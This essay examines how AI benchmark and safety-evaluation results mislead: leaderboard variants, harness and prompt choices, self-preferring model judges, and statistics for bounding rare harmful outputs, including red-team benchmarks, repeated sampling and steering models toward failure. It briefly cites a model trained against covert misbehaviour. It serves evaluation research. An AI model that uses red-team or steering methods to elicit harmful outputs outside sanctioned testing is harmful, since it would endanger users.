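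Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagree about whether all developers had the same opportunity to test private variants. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena pointed to a policy it had published in March 2024 and said that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena counted nine unreleased Cohere models that it had tested in 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI.

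A developer that tests private variants on Chatbot Arena gets users' prompts as well as scores. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with 70% of its examples from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% when the mixture had none. LMArena replied that this result doesn't show how human voters would react, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge.

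When it launched Llama 4, Meta also promoted one version on the leaderboard and released a different one to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the promoted version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. More votes would only have given a more precise score for a model that the public could not download.

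### Running rivals under different conditions

In the first week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared their announcements and found that a company typically ran its own model and copied its rivals' scores from their announcements or from public leaderboards. Marie does not object to reusing published scores, but the comparison can favour the new model, which may get the newest harness, the highest effort level and carefully tuned settings, while its rivals are represented by older scores.

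AutomationBench, one of the benchmarks for AI agents in these tables, shows how far apart the sources can be:

| Model | Anthropic's figures | OpenAI's figures | Meta's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 41.4% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | – | 49.4% |

Comparing Meta's score for Muse Spark 1.3 with Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 5 would make Muse Spark seem to lead by more than 22 points, but in Meta's own figures Muse Spark is slightly behind. Two models appear in all three columns, and their order is the same in each, so comparisons within a column may be sound even though scores differ between columns. But no column contains both GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3, so the gap between 41.4% and 49.4% is almost no evidence of which is better.

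The DeepSWE scores look easier to compare. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash about 74% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's public leaderboard runs every model four times through the same harness and lists each effort setting separately. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reports that Meta also used this harness, took its rivals' scores from the leaderboard, and ran its own model at maximum effort, a setting customers could not yet use. Muse Spark 1.3 was not on the public leaderboard on September 4.

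With 113 tasks, the standard error of a score near 75% is about four points. Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 Astra is one or two tasks, which would be much too small to establish a winner even if both companies had used identical settings.

OpenAI reports the highest score that a model reached at any effort setting, which is another way of choosing the best of several results. If five settings were equally good and each score had a run-to-run standard error of two points, the highest score would on average be 2.3 points too high. This bias largely cancels out when every model's score is chosen the same way, but not when a rival's score comes from a single setting.

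The largest documented effect of a harness in these announcements was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing. OpenAI reported scores of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the two models used different harnesses. Sol used the standard one, which carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. Astra used one that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

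ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score as 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort. With the other harness, Astra scored 99.9% at high effort and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. When both models used the standard harness, Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore about 55 points, instead of the advertised 92. Astra was a large improvement by either measure, but more than a third of the advertised gap came from the harness.

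OpenAI has a reasonable case for its harness. It disclosed the change in a footnote and argued that the two altered settings match how people use the model. It had made the same argument about GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That makes the September comparison harder to defend, because OpenAI already knew that Sol did much better with these settings and still listed its standard score of 7.8%. Triple that score would be about 23%.

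The choice of prompt can have a similar but smaller effect. In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. Its rivals' scores came from prompts without that request. Chan reports that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as the others, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

Giving every model the same prompt can still be unfair, because Sclar and colleagues found that a template that suits one model may not suit another. Leech and colleagues agree, but warn that letting prompts vary gives testers a way to favour their own models while the comparison still looks fair. Their example is how Google prompted Gemini to get its score of 90.0% on MMLU.

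Some companies have reported how they dealt with the risk of favouring their own models. For the SWE-bench comparison in August 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, and reported that the same prompt had not helped its older model o3. Anthropic raised the step limit for Claude Opus 4.1 from 30 to 100 on a customer-service benchmark, and disclosed that only one run had gone past 50 steps. In Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for an earlier Muse Spark model, Meta gave each rival the better of its published score and the score Meta got when trying to reproduce it. Because scores vary by chance, taking the better of two slightly favours the rivals over Meta's own model.

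### Judges from the same family

When a benchmark needs a language model as judge, the developer may use one of its own. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 mark the Claude models' answers on HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark of medical questions. Astra scored 63.4%, and the best Claude model, Fable 5, scored 60.9%. OpenAI followed the benchmark's intended procedure, so nothing suggests that it picked the judge to win this comparison. But if GPT-5.4 gives slightly higher marks to answers that resemble its own, that could account for the 2.5-point lead.

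A language model used as a judge may favour its own answers, a tendency researchers call self-preference. To measure it, they need to separate it from a real difference in quality, for example by having humans rate the same answers. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8.2 out of 10 and a rival's 7.6, while human experts give them 7.8 and 7.7. The judge rates its own answers 0.6 points higher than the rival's, and the experts rate them only 0.1 higher, so self-preference accounts for the other 0.5.

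Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Play Favorites*, with nine language models as judges and human experts as the reference. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, systematically scored their own answers higher than the experts' ratings warranted. They also favoured other models from the same company. Not all the judges did this, and the models are now old, so the result is a reason to check a current judge for bias rather than an estimate of that bias.

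A judge can also prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was justified because those answers were more often correct. The harmful cases were those in which a model preferred its own wrong answer. On tasks without an answer key, such as medical advice or essays, justified and harmful preferences are much harder to tell apart.

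A tester can also change the model that judges the answers. For GPT-5's launch, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with its newer model o3-mini as the judge on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. OpenAI said that GPT-4o often marked answers wrongly and that o3-mini had been more accurate on the samples it inspected. The change was probably an improvement, and OpenAI's results table included only its own models. But comparing GPT-5's resulting score of 69.6% with a rival's score from the old judge would be misleading.

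### Tests that put a rival first

Developers also publish results that count against them. In 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared each model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 did so in about four in ten.

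Anthropic did something similar in November 2025 with a test of political even-handedness. It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and measured whether they treated both alike. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. The differences are small, but the judge was a Claude model, and any preference it had for Claude models was too weak to put them first.

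The launch tables of September 2026 also include results that are unfavourable to the companies that published them. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. It also showed three Claude models ahead of Astra on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Meta's table showed Claude Opus 5 ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 on four benchmarks. No Google model came first on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam.

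These cases show that developers' tests do not always favour their own models. They are weaker evidence about how often the tests do so, because companies choose which results to release, and nobody outside knows how many unfavourable ones they withheld. A company can also gain credibility by admitting that a rival leads on one benchmark, and it loses little by doing so if its own model leads on most of the others.

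### Looking for gaming across many benchmarks

If developers generally tuned their models to the benchmarks they advertise, models should look better on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for this gap. The researchers came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work.

They first put models and benchmarks on a common scale, with a formula much like PromptEval's. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

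score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where α measures how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With an α of 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%. By fitting the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues could compare models that had taken different tests. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

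To look for gaming, Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had ever reported a score on it. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be about equally hard, which left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. Because the scale has no natural zero, the two estimates had to share one benchmark as an anchor. They repeated the calculation with different anchors and averaged the results.

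Models' measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, a gap equivalent to two to three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers split the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each anchor. On average, about 22% of the random splits produced a gap at least as large, with a range of 10% to 37% across anchors. All of these figures are above the usual 5% threshold, so the gap was not statistically significant.

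Ho and colleagues don't report how large a gap their method could have detected, but their results allow a rough estimate. If the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve, a gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant. For the method to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap would have needed to be around 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to nine months of progress. The study is therefore good evidence against gaming having inflated these scores by a year's worth of progress on average, but it could easily have missed an inflation of three months.

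A difference of three months matters when models are close in capability. The ten most capable models in the data were within about 0.2 units of each other, so a bias too small for this method to detect could still determine which ranked first.

The method also averages over all developers. If one of eight equally represented developers raised its own models' scores by 0.3 units on the optimized-for benchmarks and the others did nothing, the average gap would be less than 0.04. Some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, in which it chose the harness and counted the items. Those scores can show whether a developer trained its models for a benchmark, but not whether it dropped tasks, picked a favourable harness or published the best of several runs.

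## What a clean test says about rare failures

A safety test can avoid all these tricks and still mislead. Suppose the airline checks every reply in 500 real conversations chosen at random and finds no false promise of a refund. A sample of that size could easily miss a failure that happens once in 5,000. With a million questions a year, that rate would mean about 200 false promises.

### The rule of three

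If each reply has a probability p of being a failure, the chance that n independent replies contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would have less than a 5% chance, so testers can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. After 500 clean conversations, the airline's upper bound is 0.6%, which would still allow 6,000 false promises a year.

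Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule to doctors in 1983 with an example that Winkler, Smith and Fryback reused in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). A contrast agent used by radiologists causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. The rule's upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the risk of the old agent. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) because some were claiming to have no complications at all.

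Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks. A model that produces no harmful replies to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited one, has a failure rate below 0.57% on prompts of that kind, with 95% confidence. Lower rates often go unnoticed:

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no failure | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% | Failures a day at a billion prompts |
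|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 10,000 |

The rule assumes that testers drew the prompts independently from the population they care about. If the prompts share templates, they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts (the design effect), and the true bound is higher. The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses a quarter of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 4/n.

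### Using what people already knew

The rule of three ignores what people knew before the test, and Winkler and colleagues argue that this is wasteful. Before seeing the 167 patients, a doctor might expect the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one, and be 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the same doctor should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, compared with the rule of three's bound of 1.8%.

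They also show that using a cautious bound for one risk can lead someone to underestimate another and take too little care. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. The rule of three gives a false-positive rate of at most 3/13,000. Someone who used this upper bound as the actual rate would overstate the risk of a false positive and conclude that the baby had only about a 2% chance of having the disorder. With a best estimate of the false-positive rate, based partly on expert advice, the chance was 5.3%.

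If an earlier version of the airline's assistant had made one false promise in 20,000 conversations, the airline could use that record as prior knowledge in the same way. Its bound on the new version's rate of false promises would then depend heavily on the assumption that the two versions behave alike, which 500 clean conversations could hardly check.

### Which failure rates a benchmark can rule out

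Some critics conclude that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, disagrees and calculates when they are useful. The mathematics is elementary, as the paper itself acknowledges. It compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at a rate p or at a lower rate rp, where r is a number between 0 and 1. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

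[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

Suppose a tester thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. A run of 520 prompts without a failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which lowers its probability from 50% to 44%. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.073 and lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%.

Someone who knows how much evidence they need can work out the size of the test in advance. If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, the test has to reduce the odds by a factor of 100. When the lower rate is half the higher one, the numbers of clean prompts needed are:

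| Higher rate | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If testers can afford at most N prompts and want to divide the odds by k, the lowest rate they can deal with is approximately

ln k / (N(1 − r)).

Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 prompts. A clean test of that size can halve the odds only for rates above 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For the regulator who needs to cut the odds by a factor of 100, the limit is about one in 11,000. These limits also depend on the choice of r. Comparing the higher rate with zero instead of with half its value would halve the limits, while comparing it with nine-tenths of its value would make them five times as high.

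The formula takes a failure rate as input, but nobody knows the rate for the most serious harms. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate for any particular kind of catastrophic misuse is below the limit. If it might be, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging the benchmark further.

### A clean sheet against a single failure

For rare failures, finding one is much stronger evidence than finding none. With rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.97, which hardly changes them. A single failure multiplies them by 1.95. Kaur calculates that the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about

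ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

or 0.13% for 520 prompts and an r of 0.5. Above that rate, the clean sheet is the stronger evidence.

With rates of 1% and 0.5%, testers should expect 5.2 or 2.6 failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours the lower rate, by a factor of 7. A clean test favours it by a factor of 14. The two results therefore don't cancel out, because both are evidence for the lower rate. A single failure counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%, which Kaur notes but the paper's abstract leaves out. A clean test outweighs such a failure only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

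### Better attacks and unfamiliar prompts

Testers can also get more evidence from each attempt. Suppose a red team's method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one full attempt fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds of a 0.1% failure rate, relative to a 0.05% rate, by the same factor. If the method also succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failed attempt would reduce the odds by only a third. Kaur made up these percentages as an illustration. Real ones are hard to get because testers would have to try the method on models they already know to be unsafe and on others they know to be safe.

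When a skilled attacker sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one based on the previous reply, the prompts together count as one attempt. Counting them separately would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

The bound from a clean benchmark holds only for prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared AdvBench and another safety benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. This is expected, because the benchmarks consist of harmful requests and most people ask for something else. A clean AdvBench result therefore can't be turned into a failure rate for ordinary use. To estimate that rate, testers would need to sample real use. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks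 resemble what attackers send, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

### Asking the same prompt many times

A clean result on a prompt may also be luck. In 2023 Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts had drawn at least one harmful response from Claude 2. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Kaur points out that it didn't report how many were harmful. The rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users, was therefore between 0.24%, if each of the four prompts failed once, and 1.2%, if each failed all five times.

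Safety benchmarks typically use each prompt one to three times, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026). If a prompt draws a harmful reply 2% of the time, the chance that every reply is harmless is 90% for five replies and 5% for 150.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe replies was 7.50% with five replies per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe replies in the five-reply run, 790 produced at least one in the 150-reply run. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share of unsafe replies stayed at 0.63%, while the number of prompts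 with at least one rose from 84 to 290.

More replies per prompt therefore made almost no difference to the estimated failure rate, but they exposed many more of the prompts that produced failures. Testers should spend their budget on new prompts if they want to estimate the rate, and on repeating old ones if they want to find and fix weak spots.

Running every prompt many times takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a program to predict which clean prompts would fail later, using only each prompt's text and the results of its first five replies. The 10% of clean prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. Picking the prompts most similar in meaning to known failures worked almost as well for Qwen.

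Some of the hidden failures may be grading errors. An automated judge labelled the replies, and it agreed with one of the researchers on only 80% of a sample of 200. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, it would flag a safe prompt at least once in 150 replies 14% of the time. That is close to the 16% of Qwen's clean prompts that went on to fail. Only 3.8% of Gemma's did, which suggests that random false alarms were rarer than one in 1,000, but people would have to read the flagged replies to be sure.

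The calculations treat replies to the same prompt as independent, which Broadwater calls a practical approximation. Repeating the tested prompts provides no information about prompts outside the benchmark unless testers assume something about how the two groups are related.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such an assumption. Most of them worked at Anthropic. They use a small test to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set, even if no reply in the test was a failure:

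1. Draw the test prompts from the same population as the prompts in later use.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability p that a reply is a failure. Testers can sample many replies, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful reply from the model's token probabilities.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share S of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = a × score + b.
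5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts in later use.

The forecast for the highest score among n prompts is then

−(ln n + b)/a.

The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign in front of b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives it correctly.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, or by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts:

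| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the scores belong to the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight at the top.

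They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

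It is more dangerous to forecast too low than too high, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for such methods that lets testers penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

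In most of these tests, a failure meant that the model produced one specific sentence, which takes little compute to measure but is much rarer than harmful replies in general. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, or 17 percentage points, on average. They were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would produce such a reply in more than half of its attempts.

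A service can also fail when no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by combining the probabilities measured in the test with those read off the line.

The forecast uses the straight line in place of data on the prompts that nobody tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out that the straight line doesn't hold for several common distributions, including the bell curve. The forecast can also be much too low if a dangerous kind of task is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. The airline would have this problem if its assistant always promised refunds to stranded school groups and one question in 20,000 came from such a group. A test of 1,000 questions would probably include no questions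 from these groups, so the ten highest scores would come from other kinds of question.

None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion a day would take six. Jones and colleagues also didn't study what happens when the prompts change, as they do when attackers learn which ones work.

### Making a rare failure common

Measuring a tiny failure probability for even one prompt can take hundreds of thousands of replies. Importance sampling needs fewer. Testers make the model more likely to fail, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If a harmful reply has a probability of one in a million from the original model and one in 1,000 from the altered one, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026)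 does this by steering the model towards harmful behaviour. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. It stops replies partway through, uses the model's internal activity to estimate which are likely to end in a failure, and continues more often from those.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from the problem that successful safety training can leave no failures to count. In one test they mention, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained against covert misbehaviour had no failures of a certain kind in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.11%. If the model had also produced no failures before the training, the counts would not show whether the training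 had helped.

Their method, ALE, exaggerates the difference between the model before and after such training. For each possible next token, it calculates

p(before) × [p(before)/p(after)]^α,

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the model before training. Higher values undo the training and keep going in the same direction. If training cut a token's probability from 1% to 0.1%, an α of 1 raises it to 10%, before rescaling.

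The researchers then look for an α at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to rise in a straight line. They find it by measuring how far the altered model's replies have drifted from the original's, which doesn't require labeling any as failures. At that α, they sample and label 1,024 replies. The share of failures gives one point on the line, and the token probabilities of the failed replies give its slope, because they show how quickly those replies become more likely as α rises. Extending the line back to α = −1 gives the failure rate of the trained model.

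In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write a line of code that compares two secret codes safely. Two thousand replies typically contained no insecure code, either before or after the training. With α at 4.5, 124 of 1,024 replies were insecure, or 12%. If each unit of α multiplied the failure rate by five, the trained model's rate would be

12.1% / 5^5.5 ≈ 0.0017%,

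or about one in 58,000. The slope matters a great deal over such a distance. An error of 10% in it would change the answer by a factor of 2.4.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, some of which required hundreds of thousands of replies. Thirty-seven estimates were within a factor of three of the count, including some for rates of a few in 100,000. The largest errors were for longer pieces of code, where one estimate was eight times too low and another five times too high.

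The same 1,024 replies also allow an importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't rely on the straight line but does assume that the altered model fails in the same ways as the trained one. When the altered model failed differently, this estimate could be more than 70 times too low. A large gap between the two estimates therefore suggests that one is wrong, but doesn't show which.

All of this evidence comes from one small model writing short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts. ALE estimates how often a known failure occurs on those prompts, so it can't reveal a new kind of failure or a dangerous prompt that nobody has tried. It also requires the model's full token probabilities from before and after training, which the company that trained a commercial model can get but an airline renting it can't.

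## Evidence that scores carry over to untested prompts

Estimating rare failures from a small test requires an assumption about how tested prompts relate to untested ones. The main reply to the objection also depends on such an assumption, but for ordinary successes, where researchers can check it. The input space is vast, but a model's successes across it are correlated. If models that do well on some questions also tend to do well on others, results on a few questions can predict results on many. It would then be false that tested prompts are no evidence about untested ones, as the strong reading of step 4 claims.

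The strength of this reply depends on which untested prompts the scores have to carry over to. A model's score on half of a benchmark may predict its score on the other half but not on a different benchmark, and a model that leads on many benchmarks may still do poor work for an employer.

### Ability and difficulty

Psychologists who design exams describe these correlations with item response models. In the simplest one, the chance of a correct answer is

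1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is the ability of the person or model and d is the difficulty of the question. PromptEval uses the same formula, with prompt templates in place of models.

Suppose the airline thinks a new assistant is equally likely to be weak, with an ability of 0, or strong, with an ability of 2. It asks the assistant ten questions of difficulty 0 and gets nine correct answers. A weak assistant answers each such question correctly 50% of the time and a strong one 88% of the time. A strong assistant would therefore get exactly nine right 38% of the time and a weak one 1% of the time, so the odds are now about 39 to 1 that the assistant is strong. The airline should raise its estimate of the chance that the assistant correctly answers an untried question of difficulty 1 from 50% to 72%.

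The calculation doesn't use the number of possible questions. The prediction depends on the assumption that one number describes each model and one number describes each question. An assistant with a gap in its knowledge of skis would break that assumption, and ten questions about cabin bags would not reveal the gap. Testers also have to estimate each question's difficulty from models' results, because human difficulty labels track it only weakly, as NIST found.

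### From part of a benchmark to the rest

Full benchmarks are expensive to run, so researchers use benchmark compression, which means looking for small subsets that give nearly the same result. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 119 papers on the practice. They report that fewer than 20% of the items in widely used benchmarks such as MMLU can give results close to those of the full set.

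The simplest method is to pick the items by lottery. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared it with other methods on 70 benchmarks, including their own method, BestRand. BestRand draws many random subsets and runs a few cheap models on a larger random pool of items. It keeps the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

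| Share of items used | Text benchmarks: lottery | Text benchmarks: BestRand | Agent benchmarks: lottery | Agent benchmarks: BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.4 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

The success of random sampling is weaker evidence for a common ability than it seems, because a random sample approximates the average whether or not the items have anything in common. If a model gets 80% of a 1,000-item benchmark right, the standard error formula with the finite-population factor predicts an average error of about 3.0 points for 100 random items, close to the 3.2 in the table.

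A better test of common ability is whether earlier models' answers help to predict a new model's score. The TinyBenchmarks method uses those answers to choose items and fill in missing results. Its average error on the text benchmarks, across all subset sizes, was 3.65 points, compared with 3.47 for choosing items at random. In this comparison, using earlier models' answers did not improve on random selection.

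A subset of items that is easy for one model tends to be easy for most models, so their scores are too high together. Suppose testers use 100 of 1,000 items, each model's score has a standard error of 3.8 points, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. The error averaged over all models then has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, even with thousands of models. If the errors were uncorrelated, it would shrink towards zero as more models were added. This shared error distorts scores more than rankings.

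Methods that learn from earlier models may make poor predictions for a model unlike its predecessors, such as a much stronger one. Choosing prompts at random avoids this risk. Ling, Lin and colleagues warn that the risk also applies to methods that skip entire benchmarks and predict the missing scores from the others.

Even a perfectly compressed benchmark predicts only the full benchmark's score. A random half of the airline's reversed test would give a score close to 63.5%, even though the assistant still answered 81.5% of customers' questions correctly.

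### Rankings on a new set of images

The first studies of whether results carry over to a new dataset were in image recognition, where the main benchmark in the 2010s was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested classifiers on new images for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, collected following each benchmark's original procedure. Accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and at least 11% lower on the new ImageNet images.

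The size of the drop depended on the choice of new images. On a version limited to images whose labels most human checkers had confirmed, the 13 best models lost 0.5 to 1.0 points when allowed five guesses per image. None of the 13 moved by more than one place in the ranking.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset of noisy web images that was as different from ImageNet as they could make it, keeping only the size and number of categories the same. They then trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. There were six, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Six designs can be ranked in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Each design also improved on earlier ones by a similar amount on both datasets.

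In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because scores don't replicate even between similar datasets. The item response model shows how a ranking can stay the same when scores change. Two models with abilities of 2 and 1 score 88% and 73% on questions of difficulty 0, and 62% and 38% on questions of difficulty 1.5.

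ImageNot is only indirect evidence about language models, because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design on the new images. Their result shows that designs that learn well from one dataset also learn well from another. A company that rents a language model needs to know how an already trained model will handle prompts unlike those in its training.

Hardt doesn't expect the stability of earlier model rankings to extend to today's language models, partly because nobody outside the companies that build them knows what each model was trained on. A model may rank first because it was trained on more questions similar to those in the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same test-relevant data before testing, so that all are equally prepared.

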